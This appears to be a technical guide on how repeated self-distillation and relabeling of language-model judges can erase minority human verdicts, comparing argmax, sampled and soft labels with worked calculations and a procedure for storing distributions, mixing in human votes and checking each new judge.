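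Some loops train a judge on its own judgments. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which one model writes answers, judges them, and then compares its own judgments to decide which ones to learn from. The resulting judge agreed more closely with GPT-4 and with people than a judge from an earlier self-training method, although the gains slowed in later rounds. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* reports that models' preference for their own output grows in such loops. Neither finding shows what happens to a verdict with 30% support, because Meta-Rewarding learns from which judgment won, and agreement scores don't measure how much support a minority verdict has.

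*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) reports that researchers who train image classifiers on model-made labels most often use argmax labels, though some get better results with soft labels and a few sample from the model's probabilities. These researchers usually want to recover one correct answer, so they have little reason to track minority verdicts.

No published study appears to have compared argmax, sampled and soft labels from a language-model judge over several relabeling rounds. For judges, we can therefore only infer that argmax labels will erase a minority fastest, but the inference is fairly safe because it follows from how the labels work and the text experiments support it. The case for soft labels is less direct because none of the training loops that compared sampling with argmax-style output also trained on soft labels. Sampled labels average out to the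 soft label, so Taori and Hashimoto's bound should apply to both if the student is equally well calibrated. But nobody has measured whether a judge stays calibrated when it learns from soft labels over repeated rounds.

It is also uncertain whether a judge's top verdicts would ever behave like samples. Nakkiran and Bansal tested image classifiers and other standard methods, not language models. The overfitted GPT-2 is only indirect evidence. Developers often fine-tune a judge for one or a few epochs, which is rarely enough to fit every label exactly. Such a judge probably resembles the classifiers whose training stopped early, so its argmax labels are likely to favor the majority.

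## Repeated training on soft labels, and the case for hard ones

A student that copies its soft labels perfectly passes them on unchanged, however many rounds the developer runs. Real students don't copy perfectly, partly because developers usually regularize training, for example by penalizing complicated fits. A regularized student gives slightly different probabilities from those in its labels, and its probabilities become the next student's labels. Soft labels therefore change from round to round even without random sampling.

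In self-distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher with the same design. In the work below, both also train on the same items. A developer is running repeated self-distillation if each new judge starts from the same base model, trains on the labeled pool, and then relabels that pool for the next judge.

### Fine detail disappears first

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied a case simple enough to analyze mathematically. Each student fits numerical targets with the smoothest curve whose average squared error on the training points is within a set tolerance. The curve's values at those points become the next student's targets.

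Any set of targets is a sum of patterns, some broad and some fine. Each pattern $k$ has a number $d_k$, which is large if a smooth curve can fit the pattern and small if only a complicated one can. If the targets contain an amount $z_k$ of the pattern, then after one round they contain

$$\frac{d_k}{d_k+c}\,z_k$$

where $c$ is a positive number that depends on the tolerance and the current targets. Every pattern shrinks, and the fine ones shrink fastest. If $c$ stayed at 1, a broad pattern with $d_k=9$ would keep 90% of its size each round and a fine one with $d_k=1$ would keep 50%. After five rounds, 59% of the broad pattern would remain but only 3% of the fine one. Later students therefore build their curves from fewer and fewer patterns, or "basis functions".

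This helps at first, because much of the noise in the targets is fine detail. Further rounds remove real structure, so the student underfits. The shrinking also speeds up, since $c$ grows as the targets get smaller. Eventually the zero function fits the targets within the tolerance, and every later student outputs zero everywhere.

Mobahi and colleagues showed this with 11 noisy points from a sine wave. The fit improved over the first rounds, then became too flat, and collapsed to zero after the fourth model. They also ran more than ten rounds with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on new images rose and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels kept falling. The theory covers only squared error, but the same thing happened with cross-entropy.

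Early stopping isn't a substitute for self-distillation. Models trained once and stopped at the same training loss as the self-distilled ones had different test accuracy. A student with a tolerance of exactly zero, which is the perfect copier in the earlier calculations, reproduces its targets, so further rounds change nothing.

### Averaging among similar items

In *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, Jeong and Chung (2024) found that, for classifiers, the smoothing amounts to averaging labels among similar items. They train a single softmax layer on top of a fixed, pretrained network, using cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. They assume that any two items of the same true class are equally similar, and more similar than items of different classes. They also approximate the softmax function as linear, which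 is accurate when the logits are small.

If every class and every label is equally common, the student's output for item $i$ after $t$ rounds is

$$y_i^{(t)}=a^t\,y_i^{(0)}+(b^t-a^t)\,\bar y^{(0)}+(1-b^t)\,u$$

Here $y_i^{(0)}$ is the item's original label, $\bar y^{(0)}$ is the average original label in its class, and $u$ gives every verdict the same probability. The constants satisfy $0<a<b<1$ and depend on the penalty, the number of items and their similarity.

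The item's own label fades fastest because $a$ is smaller than $b$. The student learns what the items in a class have in common from all of them, so it can fit their average label with small weights. To fit one item's difference from that average, it has to rely on features that only this item has, and the penalty discourages that.

The output eventually becomes uniform. In one of Jeong and Chung's simulations, with ten classes of 100 items, the settings imply that $a$ is about 0.49 and $b$ about 0.66. After three rounds, counting the first training on the original labels, the output is 12% the item's own label, 17% the class average and 71% uniform. Such a student can still classify well, because classification uses only the top verdict, however small its lead. But its probabilities are a poor guide to how many people hold each view. With two verdicts, the uniform part would pull clear items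 toward 50–50 along with contested ones.

### One unusual answer among ten

Setting $b$ to 1 removes the drift toward uniform and leaves only the effect of averaging. Suppose $a$ is 0.8 and a pool contains ten similar answers about coming off antidepressants. The first judge gives "harmful" a probability of 10% on nine of them and 90% on the tenth, perhaps because the tenth leaves out a warning that the others include. The average is 18%. In each round, the student's probability for an answer is 0.8 times that answer's own label plus 0.2 times the group average.

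| Round | "Harmful" on the unusual answer | "Harmful" on each of the others | Group average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 76% | 12% | 18% |
| 2 | 64% | 13% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 14% | 18% |
| 4 | 47% | 15% | 18% |
| 5 | 42% | 15% | 18% |
| 10 | 26% | 17% | 18% |

The group average stays at 18%, so the change doesn't show in the total share of "harmful", as can also happen with drift. But all ten answers move toward that average, and the top verdict on the unusual answer switches to "acceptable" in the fourth round. In Mobahi and colleagues' terms, the group average is a broad pattern, which keeps its full size, and the unusual answer's difference from it is a fine pattern, which shrinks by a fifth each round.

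Argmax labels do better on the unusual answer. They label it 100% "harmful" and the others 0%, so the average is 10%. The student then gives the unusual answer $0.8\times100\%+0.2\times10\%=82\%$, which the developer rounds back up to 100%. This repeats every round, so the answer stays "harmful" indefinitely, as long as the student gives an item's own label more than about 44% of the weight.

The drawback of soft labels is that they keep the 10% on the other nine answers, which argmax labels remove at once. Soft labels therefore preserve a split between answers when similar items share it, while argmax labels preserve a clear verdict on an item that differs from its neighbors. Sampled labels at a temperature of 1 give the same results as soft labels on average, but they also drift.

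The 80% figure is only illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the equivalent for a language-model judge. Fine-tuning can change a judge's internal features as well as its last layer, so the judge may separate the unusual answer from the others better than Jeong and Chung's model would. A developer can check this by comparing a new judge's probabilities with its training labels on items whose labels differ sharply from those of similar items.

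### When the unusual label is a mistake

Averaging helps if the tenth answer is really like the others and the 90% was an error. Much self-distillation research assumes this, adding errors to the labels and testing whether the student recovers the correct ones.

Jeong and Chung prove that, with unlimited data, their student classifies every item correctly if the right label leads each wrong label, as a share of the labels in its class, by more than

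$$\frac{1}{(b/a)^t-1}$$

With the simulation settings above, the required lead falls from 70 percentage points after three rounds to 30 after five and 6 after ten. Another experiment trained a softmax layer on CIFAR-100 photographs after most of the labels had been replaced with random wrong ones. The last column shows a variant in which the student learns from the teacher's top two labels, each at 50%.

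| Wrong labels | No self-distillation | One round | Three rounds | Top two labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 51.2% | 52.9% | 52.7% | 52.0% |
| 75% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| 80% | 42.7% | 44.8% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| 85% | 35.3% | 38.3% | 38.4% | 42.2% |

Most of the gain from self-distillation came in the first round. The student could learn from such bad labels because the errors were spread over 99 wrong categories, so the right category was still the most common. The top-two variant worked best with the noisiest labels, but it would be useless for a judge with only two verdicts, since every item would get a 50–50 label.

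Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, prove a similar result for two classes. They assume unlimited data, equally large classes with completely distinct features, and equal similarity between all items of a class. The student learns from the teacher's soft labels. For one setting of the penalty, the theorem applies when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are wrong. With 40% wrong, the teacher gets 60% of items right and the student gets all of them right. The teacher repeats the errors in its labels, but with less confidence, and the second round of averaging reverses them. However, the student is less confident than the teacher on the items whose labels were correct.

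The benefit depends on how noisy the labels are. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, self-distillation raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points when half the labels were wrong, 6.1 points when 30% were wrong and 2.5 points when 10% were. With clean labels it made no difference, and on two other datasets it slightly reduced accuracy.

Das and Sanghavi also varied the weights given to the teacher's labels and the original labels when training the student. With half the original labels wrong, the student often did best with a weight above 1 on the teacher's labels and a negative weight on the original ones, which pushed it away from the original labels. On Caltech-256, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 increased the gain from 8.5 to 10.0 points.

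### Retraining on hard labels

The results so far favor averaging, which soft labels already provide. The case for hard labels is that rounding the teacher's outputs can also remove errors, without making the labels less confident each round.

In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) studied a model that trains on noisy labels, replaces them with its own top answers, and trains again. When two groups of items lie well apart and many labels have been flipped at random, the first round of training can still produce a roughly correct boundary because the flips largely cancel out. The model then correctly labels most items far from the boundary, including many that were mislabeled, so the second round uses cleaner labels. In the paper's illustration, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the groups were widely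 separated but didn't help when they were close together.

The proof assumes two classes that a straight boundary separates perfectly, with a gap between them, and a simple linear classifier. Each label is wrong with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and $p$ must be close to one half. The number of examples $n$ must also fall in a certain range. With $d$ features, and ignoring constant factors, retraining is sure to help when $n$ is between

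$$\frac{d}{(1-2p)^2}\log\frac{d}{(1-2p)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{d^2}{(1-2p)^2}$$

Below that range, the first model may not label items better than the original source did. The team thinks the upper limit may come from their proof method rather than a real failure of retraining.

The experiments tested the method on labels deliberately randomized to protect people's privacy. One version retrained on all the model's top answers. The other, "consensus-based" retraining, used only the items where the model's top answer matched the given label.

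| Dataset | Given labels that were correct | Accuracy before retraining | Retrained on all items | Retrained on matching items | Share of items that matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 59.5% | 56% |

Few items matched, but in the third row 76% of their labels were correct, compared with 22% in the whole dataset. Hard labels clearly improve accuracy here, and the consensus filter improves it further. But the team had 5,000 clean labels for deciding when to stop training and choosing other settings. A developer with contested items can't have clean labels in the same sense.

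Hard relabeling can still use the original labels. In *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025) derived the best way to combine a model's predictions with the given labels over several rounds of binary classification. A practical version of their rule beat the usual methods when the labels were very noisy.

### Labels more confident than the model

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, compared soft and hard labels directly. Their items come from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, so even a perfect classifier makes some mistakes. They flipped a fixed share of the labels and trained a linear classifier on them. They calculated the error with a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but the results agreed closely with simulations. For each comparison, they chose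 the regularization and the label temperature that gave the most accurate student.

When no labels were wrong, soft labels lowered the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. When many were wrong, self-distillation helped much more, but hard labels achieved nearly all of the gain. Soft labels had a clear relative advantage only with little noise or little data, where the gains were small. The team concludes that, in this model, self-distillation works mainly by removing errors, and that the smaller probabilities contribute little. An experiment on photographs of cats and dogs, with 40% of the labels flipped, gave similar results. Self-distillation improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points on medium-sized datasets, and hard labels achieved much of that gain.

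Takanami and colleagues also compared, for several training photographs, the labels that produced the most accurate student with the probabilities from the most accurate single model. The labels were consistently closer to 0 or 1 than the model's probabilities. This is an observation on a handful of photographs, not a proof, but it suggests that a developer who wants accuracy should sharpen the teacher's labels.

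A gain in accuracy from sharper labels isn't evidence that the labels are better probability estimates, because accuracy depends only on which verdict has the higher probability. For example, an item between two overlapping clusters may have a 60% chance of belonging to the first. A label of 95% can still help the student put the boundary in the right place, but it is 35 percentage points too high if the student's job is to report the probability.

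More rounds can also make the classifier worse in this model. The team considered equally common classes, very strong regularization and an unlimited number of rounds, using linear outputs that don't distinguish soft labels from hard ones. With as many examples as features and a noise variance of 1.2, the final classifier is no better than guessing. With twice as many examples, their formula gives an error of 35%, compared with 18% for the best possible classifier. The team therefore recommends stopping after a few rounds.

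Another problem arises when one class is rarer than the other. Strong regularization shrinks the classifier's weights but not its bias, the constant it adds to every item's score. Over several rounds the bias can dominate the score, and the classifier puts most items in one class. Keeping the bias from the first model largely solved this. A judge that rarely gives "harmful" verdicts could face the same problem, and checking the overall share of each verdict would reveal it.

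### The same step on a contested item

All of these results assume that each item has one true label and that any other label is an error. Suppose a developer has 1,000 similar answers with one human vote on each, 700 for "acceptable" and 300 for "harmful". The same votes could arise because every answer is acceptable and careless annotators got 30% of them wrong, or because every answer is contested and 30% of informed people would call it harmful.

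A method that removes label errors marks all 1,000 answers "acceptable" in both cases, which corrects 300 mistakes in the first but deletes 300 considered judgments in the second. Collecting more votes per answer wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because both would still give 70–30. Asking the same people again might, since careless errors are less likely to be repeated than considered views.

Suppose nine of the ten answers about antidepressants start with the hard label "acceptable" and the tenth with "harmful", and the student again mixes 80% of each item's label with 20% of the group average. If "acceptable" is the true label for all ten, Jeong and Chung's condition for perfect accuracy first holds in round four. In that same round, the judge stops labeling the tenth answer "harmful", which deletes a correct label if the answer really is harmful.

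Soft labels lead to the opposite error. A student that averages the 1,000 votes gives every answer a 30% probability of being harmful, which is right for the contested answers but far too high for the plainly acceptable ones. Hard labels are better if the developer knows that the items have definite answers, as when a judge checks whether a program passes its tests. The accuracy figures in these studies can't show which labels are better for contested items, because they count only whether the top answer matches the true label.

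The consensus filter is especially risky here because it looks like ordinary quality control. Once the model's top answer is "acceptable" for the whole group, the filter keeps the 700 votes that agree and drops the 300 that don't. The remaining labels all agree, so they don't show that anyone objected. Liu and colleagues applied a similar test in their filter for Skywork-Reward-V2, but they sent the rejected pairs back for new labels instead of discarding them.

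Negative weights on the original labels have an even stronger effect. Suppose the teacher has learned to give each of the 1,000 answers a 30% probability of "harmful", and the developer uses Das and Sanghavi's weights of 1.5 on the teacher's prediction and −0.5 on the original label. For an answer that someone voted "acceptable", the student's target for "harmful" is $1.5\times30\%-0.5\times0\%=45\%$. For an answer that someone voted "harmful", it is $1.5\times30\%-0.5\times100\%=-5\%$. Training then lowers the probability of "harmful" most on the answers that someone voted "harmful".

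## Setting up relabeling rounds that keep minority judgments

A 70–30 split in human votes can come from careless annotators or from a real division of opinion, and the right kind of label depends on which it is. A developer who wants to keep minority judgments therefore has to sort items by the cause of the disagreement before choosing a kind of label. The procedure below starts with this sorting and ends with a check that each new judge has to pass before it labels anything.

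### 1. Separate contested items from settled ones

Some items have an answer that someone can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. For others, the developer needs several human votes on a sample and some idea of why the votes differ. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that it is easy to reason in a circle, taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then using the subjectivity to explain the disagreement. One way to avoid this, which they credit to Weber-Genzel and colleagues, is to have annotators explain their labels and then have people judge whether each label and its explanation are valid. This can help separate judgments, such as a vote for "harmful" because the answer leaves out withdrawal symptoms, from errors, such as a vote by someone who misread the question.

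The way the developer asks for a verdict also affects the votes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares making raters pick one verdict with letting them mark every verdict they find reasonable. Suppose 60% of raters find only "acceptable" reasonable and 40% find both verdicts reasonable. If three quarters of the second group choose "harmful" when they have to pick one, the votes split 70–30, even though nobody thinks "acceptable" is wrong. The votes would split the same way if 30% of raters found only "harmful" reasonable and the rest found only "acceptable" reasonable.

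The same sample helps in choosing the first judge. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The model that agreed most with a single correct label per item, the usual standard, performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for several reasonable answers.

When it is unclear whether an item is contested, treating it as contested is safer. A soft label on a settled item makes the next judge slightly underconfident, but an argmax label on a contested item removes the minority judgment.

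### 2. Choose how to get the probabilities

An open-weight model that judges without reasoning is the easiest source of token probabilities. Commercial services often don't return them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that rules them out for reasoning models. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got them reliably until switching on structured output, which makes the model reply in a fixed format. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These are users' reports, and providers change such settings often, so a developer should test the exact model and output format before designing a pipeline that needs token probabilities.

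Repeated votes can be expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with thinking always on. If the prompt takes 1,000 tokens and the thinking and verdict together take 500, one vote costs 2.8 cents before any discounts.

| Votes per item | Standard error on a 70–30 item | Cost for 10,000 items |
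| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46 points | $280 |
| 10 | 14 points | $2,800 |
| 84 | 5 points | $23,520 |

Asking a judge for a stated probability takes about as much compute as asking for one vote. With a closed reasoning model, a sensible plan is to collect stated probabilities for the whole pool and repeated votes for a few hundred items, then check whether the two agree. The votes should be sampled at a temperature of 1, because a lower temperature normally understates how much they vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings per response at a temperature of 0.7 and still found that at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent score.

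### 3. Calibrate on items with many human votes

Next, the developer needs a few hundred contested items with many human votes each. Half are used to fit the temperature that brings the judge's probabilities closest to the shares of human votes, and the other half are used for the checks in step 7. None of them should be used for training.

Fitting one temperature doesn't require many votes per item, because the errors average out across items. The later checks compare individual items, so they need many votes on each. With five votes, the human share on a 70–30 item has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so a judge could be exactly right and still look wrong. With 100 votes, the standard error is under 5 points.

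Refitting the temperature for every new judge is worthwhile because it can undo uniform sharpening. But if the student has stopped distinguishing between two items, no temperature can recover the difference.

### 4. Choose the label form

Soft labels are the best default for contested items. If the training software accepts only text, the developer can sample a verdict at a temperature of 1 and redraw it each time the item comes up. Argmax labels and majority votes suit settled items, where a 10% probability on the other verdict is probably an error.

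Confidence thresholds need the same caution. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) describes a loop that adds a model's own labels to its training data only when its confidence meets a threshold that never drops below 0.7. After one round, average confidence was 0.94 for one class and 0.87 for another, so the threshold would have favored the first. The team therefore tracked the share of each class in every round. A threshold of 0.8 would keep the antidepressant answer out of the training data, so the next judge would learn nothing about items like it.

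### 5. Store the distribution, whatever the label

A developer can draw a hard label from a stored distribution at any time but can't recover the distribution from a hard label. Storage is cheap for verdicts. Ten million items with ten verdicts each take about 400 megabytes at four bytes per probability. (The petabytes that Anshumann and colleagues calculated were for probabilities over a whole vocabulary at every position in a text.)

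The record should also include the number of votes behind each probability, since 70 votes out of 100 support a 70% label more firmly than 7 out of 10. Gruber and colleagues describe a label that captures this difference by giving a distribution over the probability itself. The judge's result for each presentation order, the temperature, the model version and the round are also worth recording, because they make later failures easier to trace.

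Human votes belong in a separate file that no judge's output overwrites. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics to models that learn from earlier models. In its simulation, a line of models that used its own collapsed output as its new reference never recovered what it had lost.

### 6. Train with human labels in every round

Soft labels preserve the first judge's output, including its errors. Replacing some of each round's labels with the original human ones can pull later rounds back toward human judgments, but how much this helps depends on whether the labels are argmax, sampled or soft.

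Suppose people call 30% of a group of answers harmful, and a share $h$ of the training labels in each round are theirs. If the student copies its data perfectly, the share of "harmful" in the data changes as follows:

$$s_{t+1}=0.3\,h+(1-h)\,f(s_t)$$

Here $f(s)$ is the share of "harmful" in a judge's labels when the judge gives "harmful" a probability of $s$. With 20% human labels, the first term is 0.06.

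Under argmax labels, $f$ is zero, because the judge always gives "acceptable". The share drops to 6% in the first round and stays there.

Under soft labels, $f(s)=s$, so the share settles where $s=0.06+0.8s$, which is 30%. Any distance from 30% shrinks by a fifth each round, so if the first judge gave "harmful" only 10%, the share would be back up to 23% after five rounds. If the student lost one percentage point each time it trained, the share would settle at 26%, because the loss in the data builds up to four times the loss per round, as in Taori and Hashimoto's bound.

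Under sampling at a temperature of 0.8, the share settles where

$$s=0.06+0.8\,\frac{s^{1.25}}{s^{1.25}+(1-s)^{1.25}}$$

The solution is about 12.4%. At that point the judge's own labels are 8.0% "harmful", so $0.06+0.8\times0.080=0.124$. The share falls gradually, to 17% after five rounds and 13% after ten.

| Human share of each round's labels | Argmax | Sampled at 0.8 | Soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
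| None | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 3% | 5.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| 50% | 15% | 25% | 30% |

Even when people supply half the labels, argmax labeling halves the minority's share. Correcting a temperature of 0.8 is far cheaper than buying enough human labels to offset its effect.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 has no such pull, but the share varies. Suppose 20 sampled labels have 80% of the weight, and a large set of human labels that is exactly 30% "harmful" has the other 20%. Let $V$ be the variance of the share once it has settled. Sampling adds an average of $(0.21-V)/20$ to the variance, because the average of $s(1-s)$ is $0.3\times0.7$ minus $V$. The weight of 0.8 then multiplies everything by $0.8^2$:

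$$V=0.64\left(V+\frac{0.21-V}{20}\right)$$

This gives $V\approx0.017$, a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If each round instead combines four fresh human votes with 16 sampled ones, random variation in the human votes raises the standard deviation to 16 points. Reusing the same four old votes each round would be worse, because there is a 24% chance that none of them is "harmful", in which case the minority label would eventually disappear.

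#### How many human labels to add

Gilestro's main result concerns real data entering each generation. In his simulation, each model learns from $n$ outputs of its predecessor and $m$ real examples. Diversity, the chance that two random outputs differ, settles at this fraction of its level in the real data:

$$\frac{m(2n+m-1)}{n+2nm+m^2}$$

When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, this is close to $2m/(2m+1)$, which doesn't depend on $n$. One real example per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, whether there are two hundred or two million of the model's own outputs. Gilestro concludes that the number of real examples matters, not their share of the training set.

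For a developer of judges, 95% is less reassuring than it sounds. On a 70–30 split, the same approximation gives the share of "harmful" a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{2m+1}}$$

This is 26 points with one human vote per round, 10 points with ten and 3 points with a hundred.

The rule also applies only to drift. With argmax labels, four human votes leave 6% of the labels "harmful" in a group of 20 but only 0.06% in a group of 2,000, so the human share matters a great deal. Gilestro saw a milder form of this effect with an image generator that sharpened its outputs, which needed about 10% real data, compared with about 5% for the exact simulation.

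Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether the number of real examples matters or their share of the training data. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on many mixtures of real and generated text. The number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss and their proportion explained 34%, both statistically significant. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding generated ones almost always made the model worse.

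Rare verdicts need the most human votes. If 5% of people would give a verdict, you need about 60 votes on that kind of item for a 95% chance that the verdict appears at least once. Gilestro also found that real data protect only the topics they cover. When he used a fixed amount of real data on one topic out of ten, about half of that topic's rare outputs survived, compared with 7% when he spread the same amount evenly. Human votes should therefore go to the kinds of item where losing the minority would matter most.

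*Between the Lines* (2026) proposes a loop that automatically sends the items on which the judge is least certain to human experts and keeps the judge's labels where it is confident. This gives experts the right items at first, but a judge that has become overconfident will send them very few. Choosing items by the first judge's stored probabilities avoids that problem, and adding some at random can catch items on which the first judge was wrongly confident.

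#### Adding new labels to the old ones

The developer also has to decide whether to replace the old labels with the new ones or keep both. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on simple children's stories, then trained new models on stories the earlier ones generated. The loss on real text rose with every generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the training data included both. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain this difference, because models trained on equally large datasets of only generated stories still got worse.

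For linear regression, a team led by Elvis Dohmatob showed that the expected error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace the old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that analysis and proved that if data accumulate, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times its first value. Batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error, and the sum $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots$ converges to $\pi^2/6$.

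Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast when fine-tuning much larger models. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, they also calculated how much of the original variance survives accumulation:

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

With 20 examples per round, that is 92%. This matches the earlier result for labels, where the measure of division leveled off at 0.39 instead of 0.42.

All of these experiments used sampled outputs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested temperatures of 0.3 and 1 and left deterministic output, the counterpart of argmax labels, for later work. Arithmetic suggests that accumulation wouldn't preserve minority judgments with argmax labels. If the first batch has human labels that are 30% "harmful" and each later batch is the same size and entirely "acceptable", the "harmful" share falls to 5% after five added batches and 2.7% after ten. Accumulation helps much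 more when labels are sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The share is then still 21% after ten added batches, compared with 0.04% when each round replaces the last.

Rarer features can also disappear while the average loss stays low. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with generated faces, accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to vanish.

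Accumulation alone limits the error but doesn't remove it. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved, again for a bell curve, that the estimates converge to the truth if every new batch also contains a fixed share of fresh real data, however small, even if nobody has marked it as real. But convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated. An early error shrinks in proportion to $t^{-(1-\alpha)}$ over $t$ rounds, where $\alpha$ is the generated share. At 80% generated data, halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds, so a developer who plans five or ten rounds can't rely on convergence. The result also assumes that each model's output is a fair sample of what it learned, which argmax labels are not. With argmax labels and 20% human ones, the accumulated data would converge to 6% "harmful".

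Keeping old labels also has drawbacks, because the training set grows every round and mistakes from early judges stay in it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that generated data can accumulate until the final model is worse than one trained only on real data, and proposes weighting real and generated data differently. This is easy if the developer has stored the source of each label. Training on a fixed-size sample of all the data so far keeps the training set from growing. In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, the loss with this method was higher than with full accumulation but usually leveled off.

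Replacing only some labels each round slows drift without enlarging the dataset. By Riis's formula, replacing 5 labels in a group of 20 adds a quarter as much variance per round as replacing all 20. But replacing the whole group at that rate takes four rounds, so drift per replaced label is the same.

### 7. Check each judge before it labels anything

The developer should run every new judge on the human-labeled items set aside in step 3, plus some clear items on which nearly everyone agrees. The table uses invented numbers to show how different problems would look after five rounds. It assumes 100 contested items, 50 with 20% of human votes for "harmful" and 50 with 40%, and 100 clear items, half of them harmful. Entropy is 0 bits for a certain verdict and 1 bit for a 50–50 split, and the human votes on the contested items average 0.85 bits.

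| Cause | Average probability of "harmful" | Items below 5% | Entropy | Average gap from human share | Clear items right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No problem | 30% | 0 | 0.84 | 5 points | 98% |
| Argmax labels | 1% | 100 | 0.08 | 29 points | 98% |
| Sampling at 0.8 | 12% | 50 | 0.44 | 18 points | 98% |
| Drift | 30% | 14 | 0.66 | 17 points | 97% |
| Averaging among similar items | 30% | 0 | 0.88 | 9 points | 94% |
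| Collapsed judge | 1% | 100 | 0.08 | 29 points | 50% |

A judge trained on argmax labels and a collapsed judge give the same answers on contested items. The developer can tell them apart by checking the clear items, where a judge trained on argmax labels still recognizes plain harm, while this collapsed judge answers "acceptable" to everything. Argmax labels also do nearly all their damage in the first round. If the developer stored soft labels but still sees the argmax pattern, the likely cause is that the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving its label. A collapsed judge needs retraining from the original base model.

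A low temperature is harder to notice early because the first round changes little. After five rounds at a temperature of 0.8, items that began at 20% are near 1%, while those that began at 40% are still at 22%. A more direct test is to plot the new judge's log-odds against the previous judge's. If the points lie close to a straight line with a slope of 1.25, the labels were effectively sampled at a temperature of $1/1.25=0.8$. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are flattening.

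Drift moves individual items in both directions without changing the average. Repeating the round with a different random seed confirms drift, because different items will move. Drawing more labels per item or using soft labels fixes it.

Averaging among similar items also leaves the overall average unchanged, but it predictably moves each item toward the average of its group. In the table, the items that began at 20% have risen to 29%, and those that began at 40% have fallen to 31%. The usual calibration error doesn't detect this because it groups items by the judge's probability, and the items that the judge puts near 30% do receive about 30% of the human votes on average. Only an item-by-item comparison with the human votes shows the problem. Weaker regularization or human votes on the unusual items may help.

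The count of items below 5% can also mislead. Some of Gilestro's networks gave a little probability to everything, including outputs they had never seen, so counting the surviving rare outputs made them look better than they were. Similarly, a judge that gives "harmful" 10% on every contested item would have no items below 5% but an average gap of 20 points. For such networks, Gilestro therefore measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution, and a developer with enough human votes can do the same.

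To learn how much change is normal, the developer can train two students on the same labels with different seeds and compare them. The developer also has to compare each new judge with the human votes and the first judge as well as its predecessor, because a loss of two points a round may look like noise but adds up to twenty points in ten rounds. If a judge fails, the developer can go back to the stored distributions from the last judge that passed, fix the step that caused the problem and train again without paying for new votes.
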